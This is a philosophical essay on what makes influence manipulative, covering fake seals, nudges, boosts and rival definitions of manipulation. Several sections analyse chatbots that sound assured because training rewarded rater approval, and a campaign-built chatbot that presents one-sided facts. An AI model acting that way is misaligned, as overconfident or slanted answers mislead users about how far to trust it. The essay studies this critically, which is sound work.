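A bad product cannot pass the medical association's test at any price, but its seller can avoid the test by copying the seal. Suppose buyers' trust is worth £50,000 a year to him, printing the copy costs £500, and he runs a 5 per cent risk of a £200,000 fine. The expected cost of copying the seal is then £10,500, much less than the trust is worth. With fines of that size, inspectors would have to catch about one copier in four to deter him.

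The benefit B grows with the number of people who rely on a cue and with how much they trust it, so the most useful cues are also the most worth faking. Cialdini told Anders he had read that 98 per cent of online shoppers look at product reviews before buying, which gives dishonest sellers a good reason to write fake ones. If 100 tested products carry a seal and 25 sellers each copy it onto an untested product, only 80 per cent of the products with the seal have been tested. Each copier keeps all of his own sales but bears only a small part of the loss of trust. Cialdini worries most that if shortcuts become unreliable, people will use them less and cope less well with the number of decisions they have to make.

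Nguyen describes the result as an arms race. When shoppers learned to look for whole grains, food companies added just enough to qualify for the label. When shoppers learned that sugar near the top of a list of ingredients meant a lot of sugar, companies used several kinds so that each appeared further down. Nguyen came to distrust slick, well-produced talks, and then noticed many videos by people speaking into a webcam in a basement. He sees no end to this cycle of new heuristics and new ways to exploit them.

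That is too pessimistic about signals that are expensive to fake, such as the warranty. People can also rely on several cues at once. As a review of Wimsatt's 2007 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, independent pieces of evidence can be very reliable together even when each is doubtful, because they would all have to be wrong at the same time. If three independent cues each mislead one time in five, all three mislead together less than one time in a hundred. The review adds that this works only if the pieces of evidence are in fact independent. The badge, the reviews and the man in the white coat count as only one piece of evidence if the same seller prints the badge, writes the reviews and pays the man.

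### How finely to describe the environment

A cue has a validity only relative to some environment, and every bottle belongs to many environments. Suppose that shops sell 1,000 supplements with the association's badge, and that 10 of the badges are copies. The badge is accurate for 99 per cent of these bottles, but for none of those sold by one dishonest seller. If the wider environment counts, the copier has hardly affected the badge's validity, and his copying is not manipulation under the criterion. If the narrower one counts, honest mistakes also count as manipulation. For example, if the association's laboratory mixes up two samples and awards a genuine badge to a bad product, the badge has no validity in an environment containing only that product.

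Philosophers who define justified belief in terms of reliable processes have the same difficulty, which they call the generality problem. Wimsatt says that a heuristic that worked only in one exact set of conditions would be of little use. This counts against very narrow descriptions, since nobody learns a rule for a single bottle. But it does not tell us how broad a description should be, and Wimsatt also says that what looks like one heuristic on a coarse scale can look like a family of them on a finer one.

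The best way to repair the reply is to look at how the cue got there instead of counting cases. Shoppers rely on the seal because it is connected with quality by a process in which the association tests a product before letting the seller use the seal. The copied badge did not come from this process and would have been on the bottle whatever the bottle contained. The seal awarded after the sample mix-up did come from it, although the process went wrong. So the copier manipulates shoppers, while the laboratory only misinforms them.

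The repair makes the criterion harder to apply. Part of the criterion's appeal was that researchers could measure a cue's validity by counting right and wrong inferences, as they did with German cities, but now they have to investigate each cue's history. Many cues have no single history. People hear of brands from friends, the news and advertisements, and it is not obvious which of these is the normal route and which is the interference. In the supplement example, the advertising counts as manipulation only if recognition is supposed to come from somewhere else.

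### Mismatch without a manipulator

Cues can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. American Scientist (2008), another review of Wimsatt's book, mentions that many plants use the shortening of the days as a sign that cold weather is coming. If the cold comes early, while the days are still long, the cue misleads the plants, but nobody has manipulated them. Nguyen says that Mars is a hostile environment for people although no one made it so. Similarly, a tourist might go into a restaurant because he takes the line of people outside as a sign of good food, when they are waiting for a bus. The criterion as it stands would count this as manipulation.

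An obvious remedy is to require an intent to mislead, but this excludes the cases Nguyen considers most important at present, which are not quite intentional. For example, a junk food company may test many recipes and keep whichever sells best. It ends up exploiting people's weakness for sugar and salt, though its staff may never have intended to.

A better requirement is that the cue exists because of the response it produces. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argued that a biological trait can have a function without anyone intending it, if organisms keep reproducing the trait because of what it does. The queue outside Cialdini's nightclub is there because it attracts passers-by, while the line at the bus stop would form even if no passer-by noticed it. The junk food recipe is on the market because people respond to it. On this view, a misleading cue can meet the requirement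 through either intention or trial and error.

The repaired criterion also covers some cases that don't involve people. Cialdini describes rove beetles that use smell and touch to pass for ants. The ants feed and groom the beetles' larvae and shelter the adults, which eat the ants' eggs and young. Under the criterion, the beetles manipulate the ants. Some people will accept this, and others can restrict the criterion to people, organisations and the things they make.

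A more serious problem is that manipulation would no longer imply wrongdoing. If nobody at the company knew why the recipe sold, the manipulation came from a process rather than from anyone's scheming. Customers could still complain that the company should have found out, but that is a charge of negligence, which needs an argument about what the company could reasonably have checked. Outsiders would also find the requirement hard to apply, since they seldom know why a company kept one version of a product and dropped another.

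### A false cue to a true belief

A health department hires an actor, dresses him in a white coat and has him tell television viewers that smoking causes lung cancer. Viewers who take him for a doctor believe him, and what they believe is true. If the department uses the actor only for well-established claims, the white coat in its advertisements points to the right answer every time. Its validity there is perfect. Yet viewers who discovered the trick would have grounds for complaint, and many people would call it manipulative. (Douglas's thirst drug is similar, in that it gives prisoners who do need water an artificial sign that they need it.)

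Cialdini would presumably object to the actor, since he tells readers to refuse to watch any programme with canned laughter and makes no exception for funny ones. But his main reason for objecting to forgeries is that they make shortcuts less reliable, and an actor who vouches only for true claims does not make white coats a less reliable guide to the truth about health.

The criterion can condemn the actor only if it considers what the cue directly indicates. A white coat suggests that the speaker is right only because it suggests that he has medical training. The department's use of an actor breaks the connection between the coat and medical training, even though what the viewers end up believing is true. The same goes for a seller who copies the seal onto a supplement that happens to be excellent.

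This repair places the fault in a false belief about the speaker, which makes this kind of manipulation hard to tell apart from deception. Anyone who thinks they are different wrongs, as Anthropic does, needs another way to separate them. The repair also fits some cues badly. The woman who buys a supplement because she has heard of it may have no opinion about why she has. She believes the name is familiar, which is true. Unless we say that familiarity indicates a reputation the brand has earned, the first link is not broken, and the repair does not cover the example that best showed the damage from a failing cue.

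### Parmer's grocer

Parmer describes a case in which nothing seems wrong with the cues. A grocer knows that many customers satisfice, taking the first snack that is good enough. He puts snacks with high profit margins just inside the entrance and those with low margins by the tills. The high-margin snacks are acceptable but of lower quality than the others, and cost about the same. Many customers pick one up at the door and look no further.

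The customers' rule is sensible, and a customer who suspected that the grocer had arranged the shop to keep her from the better snacks could drop the rule and look at everything. Most customers don't suspect this, so they buy a snack once they see that it meets their standard. Parmer considers the grocer's arrangement manipulative, and probably objectionable, because the grocer exerts substantial control over what they buy. The grocer relies on customers to reason well and steers their reasoning towards his own ends.

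A defender of the criterion could say that satisficing also presumes a context in which nobody has arranged the options against the chooser. Suppose a customer finds five snacks good enough and would score them 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If they came in random order, the first acceptable one she saw would score 8 on average, but the grocer makes sure it is the 6. Although no cue is false, her rule does worse than it would in a neutral shop because the grocer has exploited it.

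The extension is somewhat plausible, but it raises the problem of describing the environment again. Shops commonly put their most profitable goods where customers will see them first. If the relevant environment is ordinary shops, the grocer has changed nothing, and her rule works as well as it usually does. If the comparison is with a random order, many shopkeepers are manipulators, including any who put the good snacks at the back only because they need the refrigerator there, unless the requirement about why the arrangement exists excludes them.

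The alternative is to deny that the grocer manipulates anyone. Cialdini might agree, since the grocer has counterfeited nothing. The intuition against the grocer is also weaker than that against the copied seal, because the customers can see what they are getting and like it well enough. Parmer adds that once a customer has a snack in her hand, going back for a better one may not be worth the effort.

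But other cases raise a similar difficulty to the grocer. A relative who sulks until the family cancels its holiday may really be upset, and the friends who press a teenager to smoke may really despise him if he refuses. Neither case involves a false cue. It seems wiser to claim only that misusing a cue in the way the criterion describes is one way to manipulate people. This claim is much easier to defend, but it can no longer be used to rule out manipulation. An influence that involves no broken cue might still be manipulative for some other reason, which the criterion does not identify.

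### The four test cases under the criterion

The criterion fits the case of the copied seal best. The imitator put the seal on the bottle because shoppers respond to it, without going through the process that makes seals worth trusting. Unlike the bypassing test, the criterion distinguishes the shopper who buys the imitation from the one who buys the real thing, without relying on any difference in how they think.

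In the pension default, a worker who takes the contribution rate as advice is right, since the employer's advisers did recommend it. A worker who keeps the rate because she never opened the letter has not relied on a cue. Neither has a complaint under the criterion, which agrees with most people's view of the case. The result is less comfortable in the case of the firm that chose 3 per cent to keep its own costs down. The criterion condemns the firm's influence on workers who took the rate as advice, but not on those who never opened the letter, although both groups may lose the same amount.

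People who sound sure and turn out to be wrong tend to lose face, so they often hedge when they know little. A chatbot doesn't run that risk, so its confidence is a weaker sign that the answer is right. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a review, notes that language models often give answers that are wrong but convincing.

Suppose a human adviser answers 100 questions. She sounds sure about 60 of them and gets 57 of those right. She hesitates over the other 40 and gets 23 right, for a total of 80. A chatbot also gets 80 right, but it sounds sure every time. A user who has learned from people that confident answers are right 95 per cent of the time will expect about one in twenty of the chatbot's answers to be wrong, when in fact one in five is.

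The chatbot sounds assured because training rewarded it for a manner that users approve of, so its influence is manipulative under the repaired criterion even if nobody at the company intended it. But a user who expects the chatbot to sound equally sure of everything will stop treating its tone as a sign of knowledge, so the same answer could manipulate a new user but not an experienced one.

The one-sided chatbot is the hardest of the four cases for the criterion, because all its facts are true and the user has checked several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a milder version of the problem. Nutrition labels give people only information, yet one might worry that they manipulate shoppers by steering them towards health and away from taste. If selecting facts is enough, almost any answer could be suspected of manipulation, since every answer leaves something out.

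A defender can reply that the user did take a shortcut when she assumed the facts were a fair sample, even though she took none in reasoning about them. Suppose twelve facts of equal weight favour each candidate, and the chatbot mentions nine that favour one and none that favour the other. That split would be strong evidence if the chatbot had picked the facts without regard to whom they helped. Here it is not evidence, because the chatbot would have produced nine such facts however good the other candidate was.

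This diagnosis seems right for a user who thought the chatbot was neutral. A user who knew that the candidate's own campaign had built it would have had no reason to expect a fair sample, just as a jury does not expect one from the defence lawyer. Whether the one-sided chatbot counts as manipulative under this criterion therefore depends on what its users had reason to think it was for, as well as on its answers.

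## Replies that look to secrecy, mistakes or the influencer's attitude

The validity criterion does not cover people who manipulate others without faking a cue, such as a relative who sulks until the family cancels its holiday. Other philosophers define manipulation by whether the influence is hidden, whether it leads the target into a mistake, or what the influencer cares about. These definitions might cover this case.

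These accounts can accept most of the objection, because none of them requires a manipulated person to think differently from anyone else. A patient may reason the same way about the pharmacist's instruction and the fraud's, even if only the fraud is manipulating her. But the accounts risk eventually having to say what counts as a good reason, the question that the bypassing test left open.

### Hidden influence

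Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) quotes their explanation that people are not conscious of a hidden influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. The definition fits a common worry about online platforms, which know a great deal about their users while the users know little about what the platforms do. It also seems to separate the fraud, who hides his lack of training, from the pharmacist, who hides nothing.

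But some manipulators act in the open. In an example that Klenk takes from Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of his aim, until she relapses and loses the promotion. Klenk adds the example of an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the advertisers target her and why, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

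Klenk also complains that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it depend on what the target notices. Under that definition, if a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the salesman has not manipulated him. Klenk thinks this shifts responsibility onto victims and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. This complaint is less convincing than the examples. Deception also depends on the target, since a lie that nobody believes deceives nobody, yet people still blame the liar. Susser and his co-authors could say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed.

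A bigger problem is that much ordinary influence is hidden. People judge a stranger's trustworthiness from a glimpse of his face, and few could say which features influenced them. If the pharmacist has a trustworthy-looking face, part of his influence on the patient is hidden, but he isn't manipulating her. The account could be limited to hidden facts that bear on the patient's decision, as the fraud's lack of training does. But a fact that ought to bear on a decision is a reason, so the account would then need to say what reasons are. It could instead count any fact that would in practice change her mind, but then a pharmacist who didn't mention his star sign to a superstitious patient would be manipulating her.

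According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Bělohrad requires only that manipulators hide their intentions. By this standard, the pharmacist is not a manipulator, whatever his face looks like. Neither is a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since his aim is obvious.

### Inducing a mistake

Robert Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) argues that inducing mistakes is what all ordinary manipulation has in common. The idea developed from his 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions*, which compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator tries to push away from their ideal settings. Ideally, people have true beliefs and attend to the ones relevant to their situation. Their strongest desire is to do what they believe they have most reason to do. Their emotions fit the facts and draw their attention to what is important.

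Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and tonight is Gretel's turn. Hansel wants Chinese food, so he sulks. He tells no lies, and Gretel already knows what he wants. But he plays on her sympathy so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve on her night. The same explanation fits the relative who sulks about the holiday.

Noggle's 2025 account adds a second kind of mistake to cover pressure. He argues that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgement about what is best. A teenager makes this mistake if he thinks he shouldn't smoke but takes a cigarette to stop his friends jeering.

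This answers the objection well, because faultless reasoning can end in a mistake, as it did for Levy's tourist with the tampered map. Noggle can accept that the shopper reasons equally well about the real seal and the copy, and still say that only the copier leads her into a false belief.

It is less clear that every manipulator induces a mistake. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a terrible cook who tells his wife to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. If she believes him, eating it may be the best thing she can do, and she need not be weak-willed to do it. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) discusses an older example in which a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man. He says he will climb a water tower and make a scene, does so, and returns with policemen who ask the clinic to keep him overnight. The admitting officer knows what the man is doing and admits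 him anyway.

Noggle distinguishes this situational manipulation, which changes the target's circumstances, from psychological manipulation, which changes the target's state of mind. A defender of the mistake account could limit it to psychological manipulation. The cook's case is harder to exclude, because emotional blackmail is one of the ordinary tactics the account is supposed to explain.

The account also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Noggle admitted in 1996 that there is no procedure for deciding which facts are relevant or which emotions are appropriate. His early version used the influencer's own standards, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* notes avoids difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality. Under this version, someone who sincerely passes on a bad argument is wrong but not manipulative, which seems right. But it can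 be too forgiving. A cult leader who thinks everyone ought to be terrified of outsiders would not be manipulating his followers by terrifying them, because he would be bringing their emotions closer to his ideal. An independent standard would count him as manipulative, but to apply it we would have to decide which fears are reasonable.

### Failing to track reasons

Gorin thinks people can respond correctly to good reasons and still be manipulated. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he gives her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In another, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming asks pollsters which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin lets us suppose the popular policies are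 also the right ones. He thinks the man manipulates his friend and the candidate manipulates the voters.

Noggle could reply that both cases contain a mistake about the influencer. The friend thinks the man is honest, and the voters think the candidate's platform shows what she cares about. Gorin himself argues that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good. He later defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The candidate argued for good policies, but would have argued for bad ones if the polls had favoured them.

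Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The second case covers the health department's actor, whose viewers believe a truth about smoking because they take him for a doctor. Renzo can accept premise 6 of the objection outright, because he thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons. For example, the fraud in the white coat can deceive a patient only if she can draw a sensible conclusion from what she sees.

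The encyclopedia's main worry about these accounts is that "reason" has many senses. The choice between them changes the verdict on the copied seal:

- Subjective reasons depend on the person's own evidence and aims. The shopper responds to these perfectly well when she buys the bottle, so the copier does not manipulate her.
- Objective reasons depend on the facts, including those she cannot know. If the supplement is worthless she has no objective reason to buy it, so the copier does manipulate her.
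- Ecological reasons depend on which rules serve her in her environment. The verdict then depends on how finely one describes the environment, which was also a difficulty for the validity criterion.

Objective reasons give the best answer here, but they work less well for Gorin's doctor, who gets a patient to refuse treatment by telling her how many people die rather than how many survive. The patient is ninety and has at most six months to live, and someone younger could use the treatment. She may have most moral reason to refuse, but the doctor's wording frustrates her subjective reasons, since she wants every treatment she can get.

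Renzo could still say that she refused for the wrong reason, because the wording of a statistic is no reason to refuse. But Levy thinks it can be one, since a doctor's wording may hint at a recommendation. We therefore can't use a reason-tracking account to classify this case until we decide whether frames give reasons, a question the bypassing test also left unsettled.

### Careless influence

Klenk's own account requires neither a bad reason nor a plan to mislead. On his definition, one person manipulates another when two conditions hold:

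1. The influencer aims to get the other person to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. The influencer disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the other person may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk compares this with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A manipulator may give people excellent reasons, as Gorin's candidate does, but only because reasons happen to work. The test is whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

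To avoid manipulating people, an influencer does not have to make them deliberate. Klenk criticises Cass Sunstein for defining manipulation as influence that fails to sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, because people often have good reasons for unreflective thoughts and actions. This criticism is close to premise 2 of the objection. Nor does the influencer have to care about people's welfare. A marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine may be indifferent to its readers' aims.

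The account's drawback is its breadth. It counts parents as manipulative when they do whatever gets a small child to obey, and cafeteria managers when they move the salad simply because customers then eat more of it. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is often permissible. He suggests that it is wrong where the context calls for persuasion. This is sensible, but people still have to work out which contexts those are.

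Klenk must also explain what it means to reveal a reason. He proposes that a method does this if it makes people more likely to act on their reasons because they recognise them. He allows that emotions as well as arguments can help with this, and acknowledges that the notion needs more work. The genuine seal shows why, since the shopper learns from it that an association tested the product but doesn't see any results. If an endorsement like this can reveal a reason, a default that conveys advice can too. If it can't, the pharmacist's bare instruction doesn't reveal one either.

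The vagueness is less of a problem here than it is for Gorin and Renzo, because we can often tell that a seller did not care about informing buyers even if we have not settled exactly what would have informed them.

### A cluster with no sharp edges

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. In *An Elusive Concept*, the first chapter of his book, Cohen (2025) calls manipulation pervasive but poorly understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest examples. The relevant features include an intention to operate someone like a mechanism, the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departure from what people would expect in the situation. No fixed set of these features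 is necessary and sufficient for manipulation.

This would explain why each of the other definitions fits many cases but fails on some. *Manipulation* (De Marco and Davies, 2026) introduces a debate in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* between Noggle and Cohen, whose books came out within months of each other. Cohen also defines manipulation broadly. He includes soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes smoothly, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad.

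The cluster view still relies on the notion of reason. Whether a shortcut is a vulnerability depends partly on whether it is sensible to rely on it, and treating people as mechanisms presumably contrasts with treating them as able to respond to reasons. Cohen can accept some vagueness in both features, because neither decides a case alone. But the view gives no verdict on a borderline chatbot, only a list of the ways in which the chatbot resembles clearer cases.

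### The four test cases compared

The definitions imply roughly these verdicts on whether each of the four test cases is manipulation:

| Case | Hidden influence | Mistake | Failure to track reasons | Careless influence | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension default | No, if workers can easily learn how the default affects them | No, if the rate suits them | No, if the employer chose the rate for their benefit | Yes, if the employer would have used any method that worked | Slightly |
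| Copied seal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if reasons are objective | Yes | Strongly |
| Confident chatbot | Yes, until users can easily learn why it sounds sure | Only if nobody has to intend the mistake | No, because nobody does it deliberately | Yes, if the company disregarded whether its manner informed users | Partly |
| One-sided chatbot | Yes, if users cannot easily detect the selection | Yes, unless its makers' standards decide and they think the missing facts irrelevant | Yes, if its makers would favour the candidate whatever the facts | Unclear, because it does reveal some reasons | Fairly strongly |

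The accounts agree about the copied seal, apart from the question of which reasons count. They disagree most about the two chatbots.

### Manipulating people with true facts

The one-sided chatbot resembles what Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls rational manipulation, which has five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. The persuader sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified.
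3. The persuader knows some true evidence that the listener might take to count against the claim.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

For example, Anna defends abortion rights to Bob but leaves out some facts about fetal development because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Breakey argues that she wrongs Bob even if everything she tells him is true and relevant. She lets him think he has the whole case while deciding for him what he should weigh, and the omission would not have its effect if she told him about it. His belief is also fragile, because he may abandon it when he comes across the missing facts.

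On Noggle's early version, Anna is not manipulating Bob, because by her own standards she is not leading him into a mistake. If the missing facts are relevant, though, she would be manipulating him by an independent standard. So would the charity fund-raisers in Noggle's 1996 paper who do not mention that most of the money goes on overheads.

Klenk's definition covers only reasons for doing what the influencer wants. Oddly, then, a campaigner who insists on giving voters true reasons to support a candidate, but conceals every reason not to, seems not to count as manipulative. Klenk could appeal to his broader explanation, on which revealing reasons means helping people respond to the reasons they have. Concealing the reasons against the candidate hardly does that, so the definition probably needs to mention reasons on both sides.

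Breakey's conditions do not fit the chatbot exactly. Its makers may not believe that their candidate is better, or training may have produced the slant without anyone deciding to leave facts out. Breakey does not claim that persuaders who do not meet his conditions are innocent, and insincere makers seem worse than Anna.

Breakey allows several exceptions. Persuaders may put their strongest points first, leave things out for lack of time, and skip what the listener already knows. Lawyers, salespeople and politicians may argue one side because their audiences expect it. Lack of space could excuse omissions in a chatbot's single short answer, but Breakey thinks this excuse no longer holds over long or repeated discussions. He also thinks rational manipulation remains possible where expectations are unclear, as when someone buys a car from a best friend who is a salesperson. Users of a chatbot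 presented as a general assistant have even less reason to expect it to argue for one side.

### Whose attitude counts when the influencer is a chatbot

The accounts disagree about the confident chatbot because nobody means to mislead its users. Requiring a conscious plan seems too strict even for people. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan plausibly manipulates them without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron suggests that it is enough for a manipulator to aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it.

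Joan at least has wishes and resentments that explain the presents. A chatbot may or may not have anything comparable, and a company has many employees with different attitudes. The people who rated the answers may have wanted honest ones, while the engineers may have wanted high ratings and the managers more subscribers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to treat such systems. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that these systems manipulate anyone. One could say that they manipulate in a looser sense, or that they manipulate when they operate without concern for how their influence works. Or one could blame designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

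Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to avoid carelessness, because most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. This is hard to defend for current chatbots, which can explain and criticise arguments in detail. It would also make too much count as manipulation, since a chatbot that taught someone a sound proof would be manipulating her just as much as one that flattered her.

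Klenk's test for designers is more useful. The meditation app Headspace sends its users messages encouraging them to be mindful. Klenk asks whether the designers would have chosen these messages even if the messages had revealed no reasons for being mindful. If so, perhaps because the messages keep people using the app, then by this test the designers are manipulating the users.

One can ask a similar question about a training process. Suppose that the people rating a chatbot's answers cannot tell which are correct, and approve of 70 per cent of assured answers and 50 per cent of hedged ones. Training for approval will make the chatbot sound assured every time, whether or not its tone is any guide to its accuracy. In that sense the process disregards whether the tone gives users a reason to believe the answer.

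Now suppose that the raters check the answers, and approve of them at these rates:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assured | 90% | 10% |
| Hedged | 70% | 40% |

If p is the probability that an answer is right, an assured answer wins approval with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), and a hedged one with probability 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p). The assured answer is more likely to win approval when p is above 0.6. If the chatbot can estimate p, training will teach it to sound assured only above that threshold, and its tone will become a sign of accuracy.

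The company might have paid for the checking only because accurate chatbots sell better. Under Klenk's definition, the company would then be careless even though its training process was not. The process matters more to users deciding whether to trust the chatbot's tone, while the motives matter more to anyone deciding whether to blame the company. Engineers could study the process by repeating the training with different ratings and seeing whether the tone changed, but they could not learn what the managers cared about this way.

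## Boosts and the difference between teaching a shortcut and using one

To help a user who believes whatever a chatbot says confidently, the company can retrain the chatbot to sound sure only when it is probably right, or someone can teach her when to trust a confident tone. Retraining changes her surroundings but not her habits, while teaching gives her a skill she can also use with other companies' chatbots.

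The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges, which steer people through the heuristics and habits they already have, from boosts, which improve the skills people use to make decisions. They think policymakers should pay more attention to this difference. Neither was trying to define manipulation, but if their distinction is the one that matters for defining it, we should ask whether an influence steers people or teaches them, not whether it works on fast or slow thinking.

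### What makes something a boost

Gigerenzer describes letters that invite women over 50 to a mammogram at a time the clinic has already booked. The booking relies on inertia, because some women who would not have made an appointment won't cancel one either. The letters often add that early detection reduces deaths from breast cancer by 20 per cent. This is true, but it means that about 4 women in 1,000 die of the disease over ten years instead of 5. The booking and the percentage both raise attendance without helping women understand what screening does. A boost would teach them to ask what the 20 per cent is a percentage of.

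According to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), a boost aims to improve people's competences, whereas a nudge aims directly at their behaviour. The competence may be narrow, such as keeping a shop's accounts, or broad, such as understanding statistics. Three marks usually separate boosts from nudges:

- Cooperation: A boost works only if the person takes part, and she can decline. A default works on people who do nothing.
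- Visibility: She has to know what the boost is for. A worker may know that her pension has a default contribution rate without realising how it affects her choice.
- Lasting effect: If people go back to their old behaviour once the intervention ends, it was probably a nudge. If the new behaviour continues, it was more likely a boost.

The last mark applies only to long-term boosts. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also recognise short-term boosts, which help in a single setting, such as a leaflet that presents medical statistics clearly. Short-term boosts largely overlap with what Cass Sunstein calls educative nudges, such as warnings and nutrition labels. The contrast is sharpest between long-term boosts and nudges like defaults.

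Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff illustrate the difference with retirement saving. In Save More Tomorrow, a nudge, workers commit now to paying more into their pensions whenever their salaries rise. The plan takes advantage of people's tendencies to give up future money more easily than present money and to stay in a scheme once they have joined. A boost might instead teach them simple rules, such as dividing their savings equally among the available funds. It might also show them digitally aged pictures of themselves, which made people more willing to wait for money in one set of experiments. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff only sketch this boost and do not claim that it would make people save more.

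Researchers taught owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in separate drawers, and to move cash between them only with an IOU. This training improved the owners' financial practices more than a standard accounting course did. The training was a boost that taught a heuristic, so boosts and nudges cannot be distinguished by whether they rely on careful reasoning or shortcuts.

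### Working out what a positive test means

The best-studied boost teaches people to use natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages. Suppose that 1 per cent of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of the women without cancer. A woman who tests positive wants to know how likely it is that she has the disease. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

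(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Few people can do this in their heads, and those who overlook how rare the disease is will guess far too high. With natural frequencies she can reason as follows:

1. Imagine 1,000 women at the screening. About 10 have cancer and 990 do not.
2. Of the 10 with cancer, 8 test positive.
3. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 test positive.
4. So about 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer, which is just under 8 per cent.

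This is easier because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so she only has to compare 8 with 103.

Once she knows the method, she can apply it elsewhere. Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, describe a clinic where 10 per cent of walk-in patients have sepsis. A set of symptoms appears in 80 per cent of the patients with sepsis and 10 per cent of the others. Among 100 patients, 8 with sepsis and 9 without it have the symptoms, so a patient with the symptoms has a 47 per cent chance of sepsis. The symptoms are about as accurate as the mammogram, and the chance is six times higher than in the mammogram example mainly because sepsis is ten times as common in the clinic as cancer is at the screening.

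Gigerenzer reports that 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists worked out the chance of cancer correctly from probabilities, and 87 per cent did after learning to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies. This comparison does not separate the effect of the format from that of the teaching. A study of 135 Beijing schoolchildren separates the two better. None of the children could solve problems that used conditional probabilities, but most sixth-graders, a third of fifth-graders and a sixth of fourth-graders could solve them when they used natural frequencies.

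The skill also seems to last, since people who learned to construct natural frequencies in a course lasting under two hours did just as well about three months later. Gigerenzer helped develop the method, but a Cochrane review he cites also found that patients and health professionals understand natural frequencies better than probabilities.

This kind of training can protect people from true statements that mislead. In 1995 a British medicines committee warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women rejected the pill, and according to Herzog and Hertwig an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. The committee presumably meant to inform people, but someone who wanted to scare women off the pill could have used the same true statement.

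### Training people to recognise manipulation

Other boosts target manipulation itself. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) studied advertisements that companies tailor to a person's character. They showed ten advertisements for beauty products, five written for extraverts and five for introverts, to British women aged 18 to 40. The women had to say whether each one was aimed at their own personality, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

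Half of the 284 women in the first experiment began with an eight-question test of extraversion and learned how they compared with other people. The rest answered questions about their attitude to technology. The women who had learned about their extraversion judged 90 per cent of the advertisements correctly, while the others judged 64 per cent correctly.

A second experiment, with 544 women, gave no feedback before the task. Women who only read a description of extraversion scored 72 per cent, hardly better than the 70 per cent of those who read an irrelevant description. Women who also filled in the extraversion questionnaire scored 83 per cent. So thinking about their own personality helped the women much more than being told which trait the advertisers had in mind.

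The 26-point gain in the first experiment probably overstates how well the women learned to recognize advertising targeted at them. The researchers used the questionnaire to decide who was an extravert, and therefore which answers were correct, so telling a woman her result gave her half of what she needed to answer each question. Moderately extraverted women, whose type was less obvious, did not benefit from the questionnaire unless they also got feedback. Knowing how one will be classified is still useful if advertisers classify people the same way, but they can target many traits besides extraversion.

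The experiments also measured only whether women could recognise a targeted advertisement, not whether they could resist it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, give some reason for doubt. In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, they showed people political advertisements that did or did not match how open they were to new experiences. Some of the matching advertisements came with a pop-up warning about targeting. Participants rated how persuasive they found each one on a five-point scale:

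| | Not targeted | Targeted, with warning | Targeted, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
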